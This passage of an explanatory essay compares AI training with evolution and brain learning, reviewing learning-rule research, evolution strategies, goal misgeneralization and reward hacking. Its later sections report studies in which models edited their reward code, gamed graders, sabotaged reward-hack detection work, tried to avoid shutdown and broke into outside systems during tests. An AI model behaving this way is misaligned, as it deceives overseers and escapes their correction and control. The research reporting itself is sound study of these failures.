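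A version with only one layer of adjustable weights used both patterns and didn't reproduce the long initial period in which real mice performed at chance. Two layers behave differently because the effect of a path through them depends on the product of its weights. If both weights are 0.01 and the input is 1, the gradient for each is only 0.01 times the error, so the weights barely change. Once both reach 0.5, the same error produces a gradient 50 times larger. Paths that grow early can therefore become much stronger than the others, and a slight initial preference can determine which pattern the network learns to use. The ten mice that didn't learn resembled simulations that got stuck at an early stage.

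In this model, errors like those of TD learning supply the teaching signal and gradients determine how the weights change. The errors are simpler than full TD errors because each trial has one choice followed by its outcome, so the model doesn't have to bootstrap from later predictions. All the visual connections to the striatum share one error, which makes the errors more specific than a global signal but less specific than signals for individual neurons. Unlike the partial errors in Daw's proposal, they don't combine into a single error for the whole striatum.

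The evidence for gradients is strongest in the second layer, where Liebana and colleagues measured and changed dopamine. The weight transport problem remains for the first layer, and they didn't look for a cortical signal that could solve it. The model also needed restricted connections because a fully connected version couldn't reproduce the data. The researchers accept that other learning rules might explain some of their findings.

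### Similar representations

Trained language models and human brains also respond to language in related ways. In a typical study, people read sentences in a brain scanner, and researchers record a model's activations on the same sentences. They find a weighted sum of the activations that predicts the brain activity, then test it on sentences they left out. Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 models this way in 2021. On some data sets, the best models predicted nearly all of the variation that wasn't noise. Models that predicted the next word better also tended to predict brain activity better.

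Even if a model predicted brain activity perfectly, that would be little evidence about the brain's learning rule, because the comparison is between what the two systems have learned, not how they learned it. If a predictive coding network reached the same weights as a network trained with backpropagation, the two would predict brain activity equally well. Nearly all modern language models learn by backpropagation, so these studies can rarely compare it with another learning rule.

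A network's match to brain activity can also be misleading. Schrimpf and colleagues found that untrained networks with random weights predicted brain activity fairly well. In 2024, Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues re-examined one of the main data sets and found that these untrained networks predicted nothing beyond what a sentence's length and its position in the passage could explain. Those two features and the meanings of individual words also accounted for most of the trained models' success.

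Research on vision has a similar problem. In 2021, Chengxu Zhuang and colleagues found that networks trained on images without labels could match activity in the visual cortex of monkeys about as well as networks trained to name what the images showed. If networks with different objectives match the brain equally well, the match can't identify the brain's objective, let alone how its synapses change. Comparing how brains and models change while they learn is more informative. Liebana's one-layer network learned the task too, but the researchers could reject it because it didn't go through the same stages as the mice.

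## Which comparison predicts how trained models behave

Alex Turner asked Sourbut what would follow if a network's tendencies came mostly from its design and not from gradient descent. In that case, any other method of finding weights that fit the data would produce a similar network, and it would hardly matter whether brains or evolution use gradients.

### Networks found by guessing

A network's design can favor some functions over others. One example is a tiny network with two weights and one hidden unit, a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which passes on positive values and outputs 0 for negative ones. Suppose that all inputs are positive and that we pick both weights at random between −1 and 1. Whenever the first weight is negative, the network outputs 0, whatever the second weight is. Half of all possible settings therefore compute the same very simple function, and the other half are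 divided among all the other functions the network can compute.

*Neural Redshift* (Teney and Hartmann, 2024) found that larger networks with random weights also produce functions of some levels of complexity far more often than others. A bias towards simple functions depends on components such as ReLUs, and other designs can favour any level of complexity. Transformers get their biases from the same components.

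This weakens a common argument for pessimism, that countless goals would fit the training data, so the chance of getting the intended one is very small. The argument treats every goal as equally likely, but in the tiny network one function takes up half the possibilities. This doesn't show that the favoured goal is the one developers want.

*Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) tested whether these leanings are enough for a network to learn well without gradients. One of its methods, guess and check, draws all the weights at random, keeps the network if it classifies every training image correctly, and otherwise starts again. Random guessing would get 16 two-way choices right about once in 65,536 attempts, and each extra image would double the number of attempts needed, so the method works only on very small tasks. On those tasks, the guessed networks did about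 as well on new images as networks trained by SGD. Chiang and colleagues concluded that good generalization doesn't depend strongly on the optimizer.

Peleg and Hein found a flaw in the comparison in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024). They produced 2,000 small networks by SGD and 2,000 by guessing, all of which correctly sorted 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the starting weights Chiang and colleagues used, SGD averaged 83.6 percent accuracy on new images and guessing 82.8 percent. But those weights were so large that the loss became tiny as soon as a network got the training images right, so the gradients almost vanished and SGD in effect stopped early. With a standard choice of smaller starting weights, SGD reached 96.3 percent. Guessing didn't improve, because scaling a layer's weights doesn't change which answer such a network gives.

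On this task, the design raised the networks' accuracy from the 50 percent expected by chance to about 83 percent, and gradient descent added most of the remaining improvement. Their relative contributions depend on what engineers change. Making the networks wider helped SGD but hardly affected the guessed networks, so Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit to SGD. Making them deeper hurt both similarly, which suggests that the design caused the harm.

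A proof in *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) explains why guessing works. It considers a large ReLU network of width W and depth D whose weights are random except that they must fit the training data. If a smaller network of width w and depth d could also fit the data, it can be built into the large one in an enormous number of ways, which outnumber the settings that fit the data but fail on new examples. Ignoring constants and some smaller factors, the number of examples needed grows with w × d × W × D. For a network 10 units wide and 5 layers deep inside one 1,000 wide and 100 deep, the product is 5 million, while the large network has about 100 million weights. Nobody could run this learner in practice, but the proof shows that an optimizer doesn't need a bias toward simplicity to generalize.

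These studies all test networks on new examples of the kind they were trained on. The worry about goals is that networks can agree on all such examples but differ on other kinds, so even perfect agreement between guessing and SGD on these tests wouldn't resolve that worry.

If the answer to Turner's question is that design matters far more than the optimizer, the long dispute over whether brains follow gradients loses most of its relevance to AI. The brain would still be a closer analogy than evolution, because, as Pope points out, genes affect behaviour far less directly than weights do. If the optimizer matters more, the details of each learning rule matter too. Natural selection would then be a doubtful guide even though it follows the gradient on average, and the brain would be a good guide only if its unknown learning rule had similar biases to SGD.

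### Language models trained by evolution strategies

Researchers can now put a version of the question to language models. **Evolution strategies** (ES) train a model without calculating gradients. The computer makes, say, 30 copies of the model, adds different random noise to every weight of each copy, and scores the copies on a task. It then moves the original weights by

Δθ = α × average of (Zᵢεᵢ)

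where εᵢ is the noise added to copy i, Zᵢ is that copy's score relative to the others, and α is the learning rate. Suppose there are only two copies, and a certain weight received noise of 0.8 in the better one and −0.3 in the worse one. Their relative scores are 1 and −1, so the weight moves by α × (0.8 + 0.3)/2 = 0.55α. This is the same kind of averaging over mutations that makes natural selection approximate a gradient.

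In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) reported the first successful use of ES to train all the weights in models with billions of weights. Their main test was Countdown, in which a model must combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. ES beat PPO and GRPO, the reinforcement learning methods described earlier, on all seven models. The smallest model, with half a billion weights, reached 14.4 percent accuracy with ES and at most 0.5 percent with reinforcement learning.

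*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) then compared the same ES method with a different implementation of GRPO. Two of the models it tested were also in the earlier study. The table shows accuracy on Countdown in percent.

| Model and study | ES | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights, Qiu and colleagues | 37.3 | 13.9 to 14.8 |
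| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights, Abdi and colleagues | 53.0 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights, Qiu and colleagues | 16.8 | 13.0 to 14.5 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights, Abdi and colleagues | 15.2 | 37.6 |

GRPO did far better in the second study than in the one by Qiu and colleagues, so the way they ran GRPO may explain much of ES's original advantage. In the second study, GRPO outscored ES in seven of eight comparisons across four tasks and two models, usually by a few points.

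The models differed more on tasks they were not trained on. Abdi and colleagues tested a model's common sense while it learned Countdown. With ES, the model stopped improving at Countdown after about 200 steps, but its common-sense score kept falling and eventually dropped by about 10 percent. With GRPO, the common-sense score stayed about the same.

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) identified the probable source of the damage in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*. They used ES and GRPO to train a 4-billion-weight model on arithmetic, mathematics, chemistry and reading comprehension, one after another. The two methods reached about the same accuracy on these tasks when ES stopped after 100 steps per task, but they changed the model very differently.

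| After all four tasks | ES | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Total distance the weights moved | 173 | 1.84 |
| Weights that hardly changed | 2.1% | 87.7% |
| General knowledge (77.5% before training) | 73.8% | 78.3% |
| Following instructions (79.7% before training) | 81.9% | 78.4% |

Nearly all the movement under ES was a random walk. If the task doesn't depend on most directions in weight space, the noise in those directions doesn't fully cancel, so it accumulates with each step. In theory, the squared distance moved after T steps is α²Td/N, for d weights and N copies. With α = 0.00075, 100 steps, 4 billion weights and 30 copies, the distance should be about 87. Hoy and colleagues measured 87.28 after the first task.

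The weight changes from ES and GRPO were almost at right angles, yet models with weights anywhere on the straight line between the two trained models did well on the trained tasks. So the sideways movement does little harm to performance on those tasks. It can harm abilities that aren't scored during training, but it doesn't always, since instruction following improved.

Qiu and colleagues also found a difference that matters more for alignment. They rewarded a model for answers close in length to the shortest correct one, without rewarding correctness. Models trained with GRPO sometimes learned to produce short strings of nonsense symbols unless a strong penalty kept them near their original behaviour. Models trained with ES reached similar rewards without a penalty and never did this in their runs. They suggest this is because ES scores many models with slightly different weights. If a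 trick earns 1 with exactly the right weights but 0.2 after slight changes, ES will tend to move towards a legitimate solution that earns 0.9 and falls only to 0.85. They acknowledge that they have no direct evidence for this mechanism, and one test with four runs per setting is weak evidence that models trained with ES exploit flawed rewards less.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) contrasts reinforcement learning in animals, which strengthens a single action through something like dopamine feedback, with evolution, which selects among "patterns of life". The paper uses evolution strategies (ES) to train models to judge their own knowledge, because the reward depends on how two separate answers relate to each other.

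Turner was therefore partly right. Methods with and without gradients can reach similar accuracy, so a model's success at its task reveals little about how it learned. But the learning rule affects what else changes in the model, which would include any unwanted goals. These experiments can't show how large the effect on goals would be, because every model was pretrained with gradient descent, including those that ES later adjusted.

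### What each comparison predicts about goals

The comparisons need to make predictions before experiments can test them, and people on both sides have often left theirs vague. A trained model could turn out in at least these ways:

| Result | If training resembles evolution | If training resembles learning in a brain |
|---|---|---|
| It pursues a **correlate**, something that accompanied reward in training | Expected, as with the human taste for sugar | Expected, as when someone comes to love rainy days after happy ones by the fire |
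| It pursues **reward itself** and would tamper with the scoring to get it | Not expected, since few people try to spread their genes | Possible if it discovers a direct way to get reward |
| It has **habits** that appear in situations resembling its training | Possible, since many animals have fixed responses | Strongly expected |

Evidence that a model pursues a correlate doesn't favor either comparison, because both predict it. They differ over how far developers could foresee the correlate. Soares expects something odd and convoluted that nobody would have guessed, while Pope expects something that follows fairly directly from what developers rewarded.

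Reward is a better test. Evolution's counterpart of reward is reproductive success, which no animal could detect or understand until recently, while a brain's reward is an internal signal that arrives within seconds. In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner let rats press a lever that electrically stimulated parts of their brains, and some rats pressed it over and over. People also take drugs that act on the reward system. But most people don't organize their lives around reward, and Turner and Pope expect the same of most trained systems. A model that tampered with its scoring would therefore resemble some cases of learning within a lifetime, but it wouldn't be typical.

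The two comparisons also lead to different predictions about context. Animals often learn that a lesson applies only in a particular place. If a rat learns to fear a sound in one box and loses the fear in another, the fear often returns when the rat goes back to the first box, which psychologists call renewal. Natural selection has no close counterpart, because a gene doesn't depend on where selection favoured it. The brain comparison could therefore have led someone to predict that correcting a model in one setting might leave its old behaviour intact in another.

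### Agents that learned the wrong goal

The first clear laboratory cases came from games. Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues described several in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, circulated in 2021 and published in 2022. In one game, CoinRun, an agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin, which was always at the right-hand end during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. It had kept its abilities but used them to pursue the wrong goal, a failure called **goal misgeneralization**.

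Another of their games rewarded agents for opening chests with keys. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key was a good policy. In a test with many keys and few chests, the agents collected far more keys than they could use. This behavior resembles the human appetite for sugar, which was useful while sugar was scarce. It also resembles the hoarding of someone who grew up poor and later became rich, so the result supports the two comparisons about equally.

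Developers can learn something about control from CoinRun, where the problem shrank considerably when the researchers moved the coin in even a small percentage of the training levels. Pope's advice, to attend to exactly what training rewards, would have worked here because the ambiguity was in the levels, where a developer could have noticed it. An equivalent ambiguity in a language model's training data would be much harder to find.

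In 2022, Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind published an example relevant to whether trained agents pursue reward itself. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order, and during training it could follow an expert that knew the order. The researchers later replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent kept following the partner and losing points, even though it could observe the losses. It had learned to follow, and it didn't try other ways to get reward when following stopped working.

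They found a similar error in Gopher, a language model that learned the task from examples in its prompt, without new weight updates. Each example contained an expression with two missing values, which the model had to ask the user for before working out the answer. When no values were missing, it sometimes still asked a pointless question such as "What's 6?" before answering.

These systems were weak, and an agent that can't understand what its designers want can't want it either, so the problem might disappear with greater intelligence. Modern language models are a better test because they understand their developers' intentions quite well.

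### When cheating spreads

**Reward hacking** means getting a high score in a way the developers didn't intend. The model that wrote only "yes" was an early example. In 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on a series of tasks that allowed increasingly sophisticated kinds of gaming, from echoing a user's political views to altering a checklist. They then gave the models access to a copy of the code that calculated their reward. A model trained on the whole series edited this code in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730. A version without this training never did so in 100,000 trials. Editing the code comes close to pursuing reward itself, but the trained model rarely did it.

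In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Mia Taylor and colleagues tested whether models trained to cheat in harmless ways would also misbehave in other ways. They fine-tuned models on about a thousand examples of an assistant gaming simple tasks, such as filling a poem with whatever words the grader was counting. The models went on to cheat at new tasks and, when given a choice of graders, preferred the less knowledgeable one. The most capable model, GPT-4.1, also wrote fantasies about ruling as a dictator and tried to avoid being shut down.

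These models were trained to imitate examples, one token at a time, without any reward, yet they seem to seek reward. A natural explanation is that they had already learned during pretraining how a person who games tests might behave in general, and the examples made them act like such a person. Neither evolution nor Olds and Milner's rats had previously learned a range of characters to draw on.

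Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic produced the effect with real reinforcement learning in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. They told a model about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks that they knew were vulnerable and that Anthropic had used for its own models. One trick was to end a program early with a code that made it look as if every test had passed. At about the same time as the model learned such tricks, its behavior got worse in ways that nobody had rewarded. It reasoned about malicious goals and cooperated with people who described harmful plans. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work about 12 percent of the time.

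MacDiarmid and colleagues then changed only the training prompt, adding a sentence that told the model cheating was acceptable in these tasks. This method is called **inoculation prompting**. The model cheated as much as before, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 percent. Jan Betley and colleagues had reported a similar result earlier in 2025. Models they trained to write insecure code without telling the user became broadly hostile, but models trained to write the same code for a user who wanted it for a security class did not.

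People also learn different lessons from the same act in different circumstances. A person who bluffs at poker every week needn't become a liar at work, because everyone at the table has agreed to the bluffing. The brain comparison therefore makes inoculation easier to understand than natural selection does, since selection acts on results and would treat the two kinds of cheating alike. But Soares could point out that the models trained with and without the extra sentence earned much the same reward and ended up with very different dispositions, so the reward didn't determine which dispositions a model would develop. Developers did find a way to influence those dispositions, but only after they had seen them go wrong.

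The same study included a close parallel to renewal. Ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent on longer tasks. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns more generally that common remedies can hide this sort of misbehaviour until something in the context triggers it. In February 2026, Maxime Riché and a co-author raised the same doubt about the results of inoculation, since a model may simply tie its behaviour to the prompts it saw in training. These findings are the best evidence here for habits that depend on the situation, and so for the brain comparison. However, nobody seems to have used renewal to predict them, so by 1a3orn's own standard they are weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be.

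The optimizer also affects reward hacking. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) argues that a faulty reward is only part of the cause, because hacking also requires the weights to drift in directions that raise the score without improving the work. Its method takes a few training steps on clean examples, records the main directions in which the weights move, and keeps later updates close to them. The paper reports that this delays hacking substantially. Developers may therefore be able to reduce cheating without finding every flaw in the reward.

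Restricting gradients isn't a complete answer, because selection without gradients can also exploit a faulty measure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, finds the problem in several kinds of training and also when a program picks the highest-scoring of many answers without changing any weights. For example, if the scorer gives long answers higher scores, the program picks longer ones. The survey suggests that models begin with isolated tricks, such as padding an answer or agreeing with the user, and that stronger training can turn these into broader misbehaviour. If so, Qiu's result with ES may reflect how weakly ES optimized the model, and a longer search might have found the nonsense symbols.

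In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their agents had broken into outside organizations' systems during tests. These incidents don't show which comparison better predicts how trained models behave, because nobody had varied the training to find out what caused the break-ins.

### The case for using neither

1a3orn preferred the brain to evolution as an analogy but didn't recommend relying heavily on either. In the 2023 discussion, 1a3orn wrote that knowing even fairly little about deep learning makes the evolutionary comparison unnecessary, and that reasoning from brains to networks is often a bad idea too. Someone who wants to know whether a falling learning rate helps can train one network with it and one without, then compare the results.

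Research on how misbehaviour spreads has produced direct explanations of this kind. In 2025, OpenAI researchers studied models that had become broadly hostile after narrow training and found internal features that corresponded to characters, including a toxic one that controlled much of the effect. A few hundred examples of good behaviour were enough to reverse it. *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026) examines why a model that learns to give bad medical advice also becomes bad in other areas. Researchers could produce a model that was bad only at medicine, but they had to penalize it for changing elsewhere. Without the penalty, the model became bad in general, a solution that fitted the training data with a smaller change to the weights and was more stable when they added noise. This is a measured inductive bias in something close to a model's character, and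 neither comparison would have supplied it.

The critic who proposed selective breeding as a comparison adds that people rarely undergo such swings in personality after a few rewards, and suspects that backpropagation may be responsible for the difference. The brain comparison also leaves out developers' freedom to choose the reward. Parents can't change the fact that human brains often reward cruelty, cheating and lying, but developers can at least try to reward something better. The critic concludes that arguing over whether evolution, breeding or brains make the best comparison may distract from experiments on the models themselves.

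Sourbut doubted that researchers knew enough about deep learning to do without the comparison with evolution, and much of what they have learned since supports him. Researchers were surprised to find that narrow training can cause wider misbehaviour, and the explanations came afterwards. Those explanations are also based on models that developers could stop and retrain, while the argument from contraception is about minds that have become able to change their own circumstances. Experiments can't yet reproduce that situation safely, so anyone making claims about it has to extrapolate from other cases.

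Even extrapolating from existing models isn't straightforward. Researchers can keep the model, tasks and rewards the same, change one sentence in the prompt, and still disagree about whether that sentence removed the misbehaviour or only determined when it would appear.
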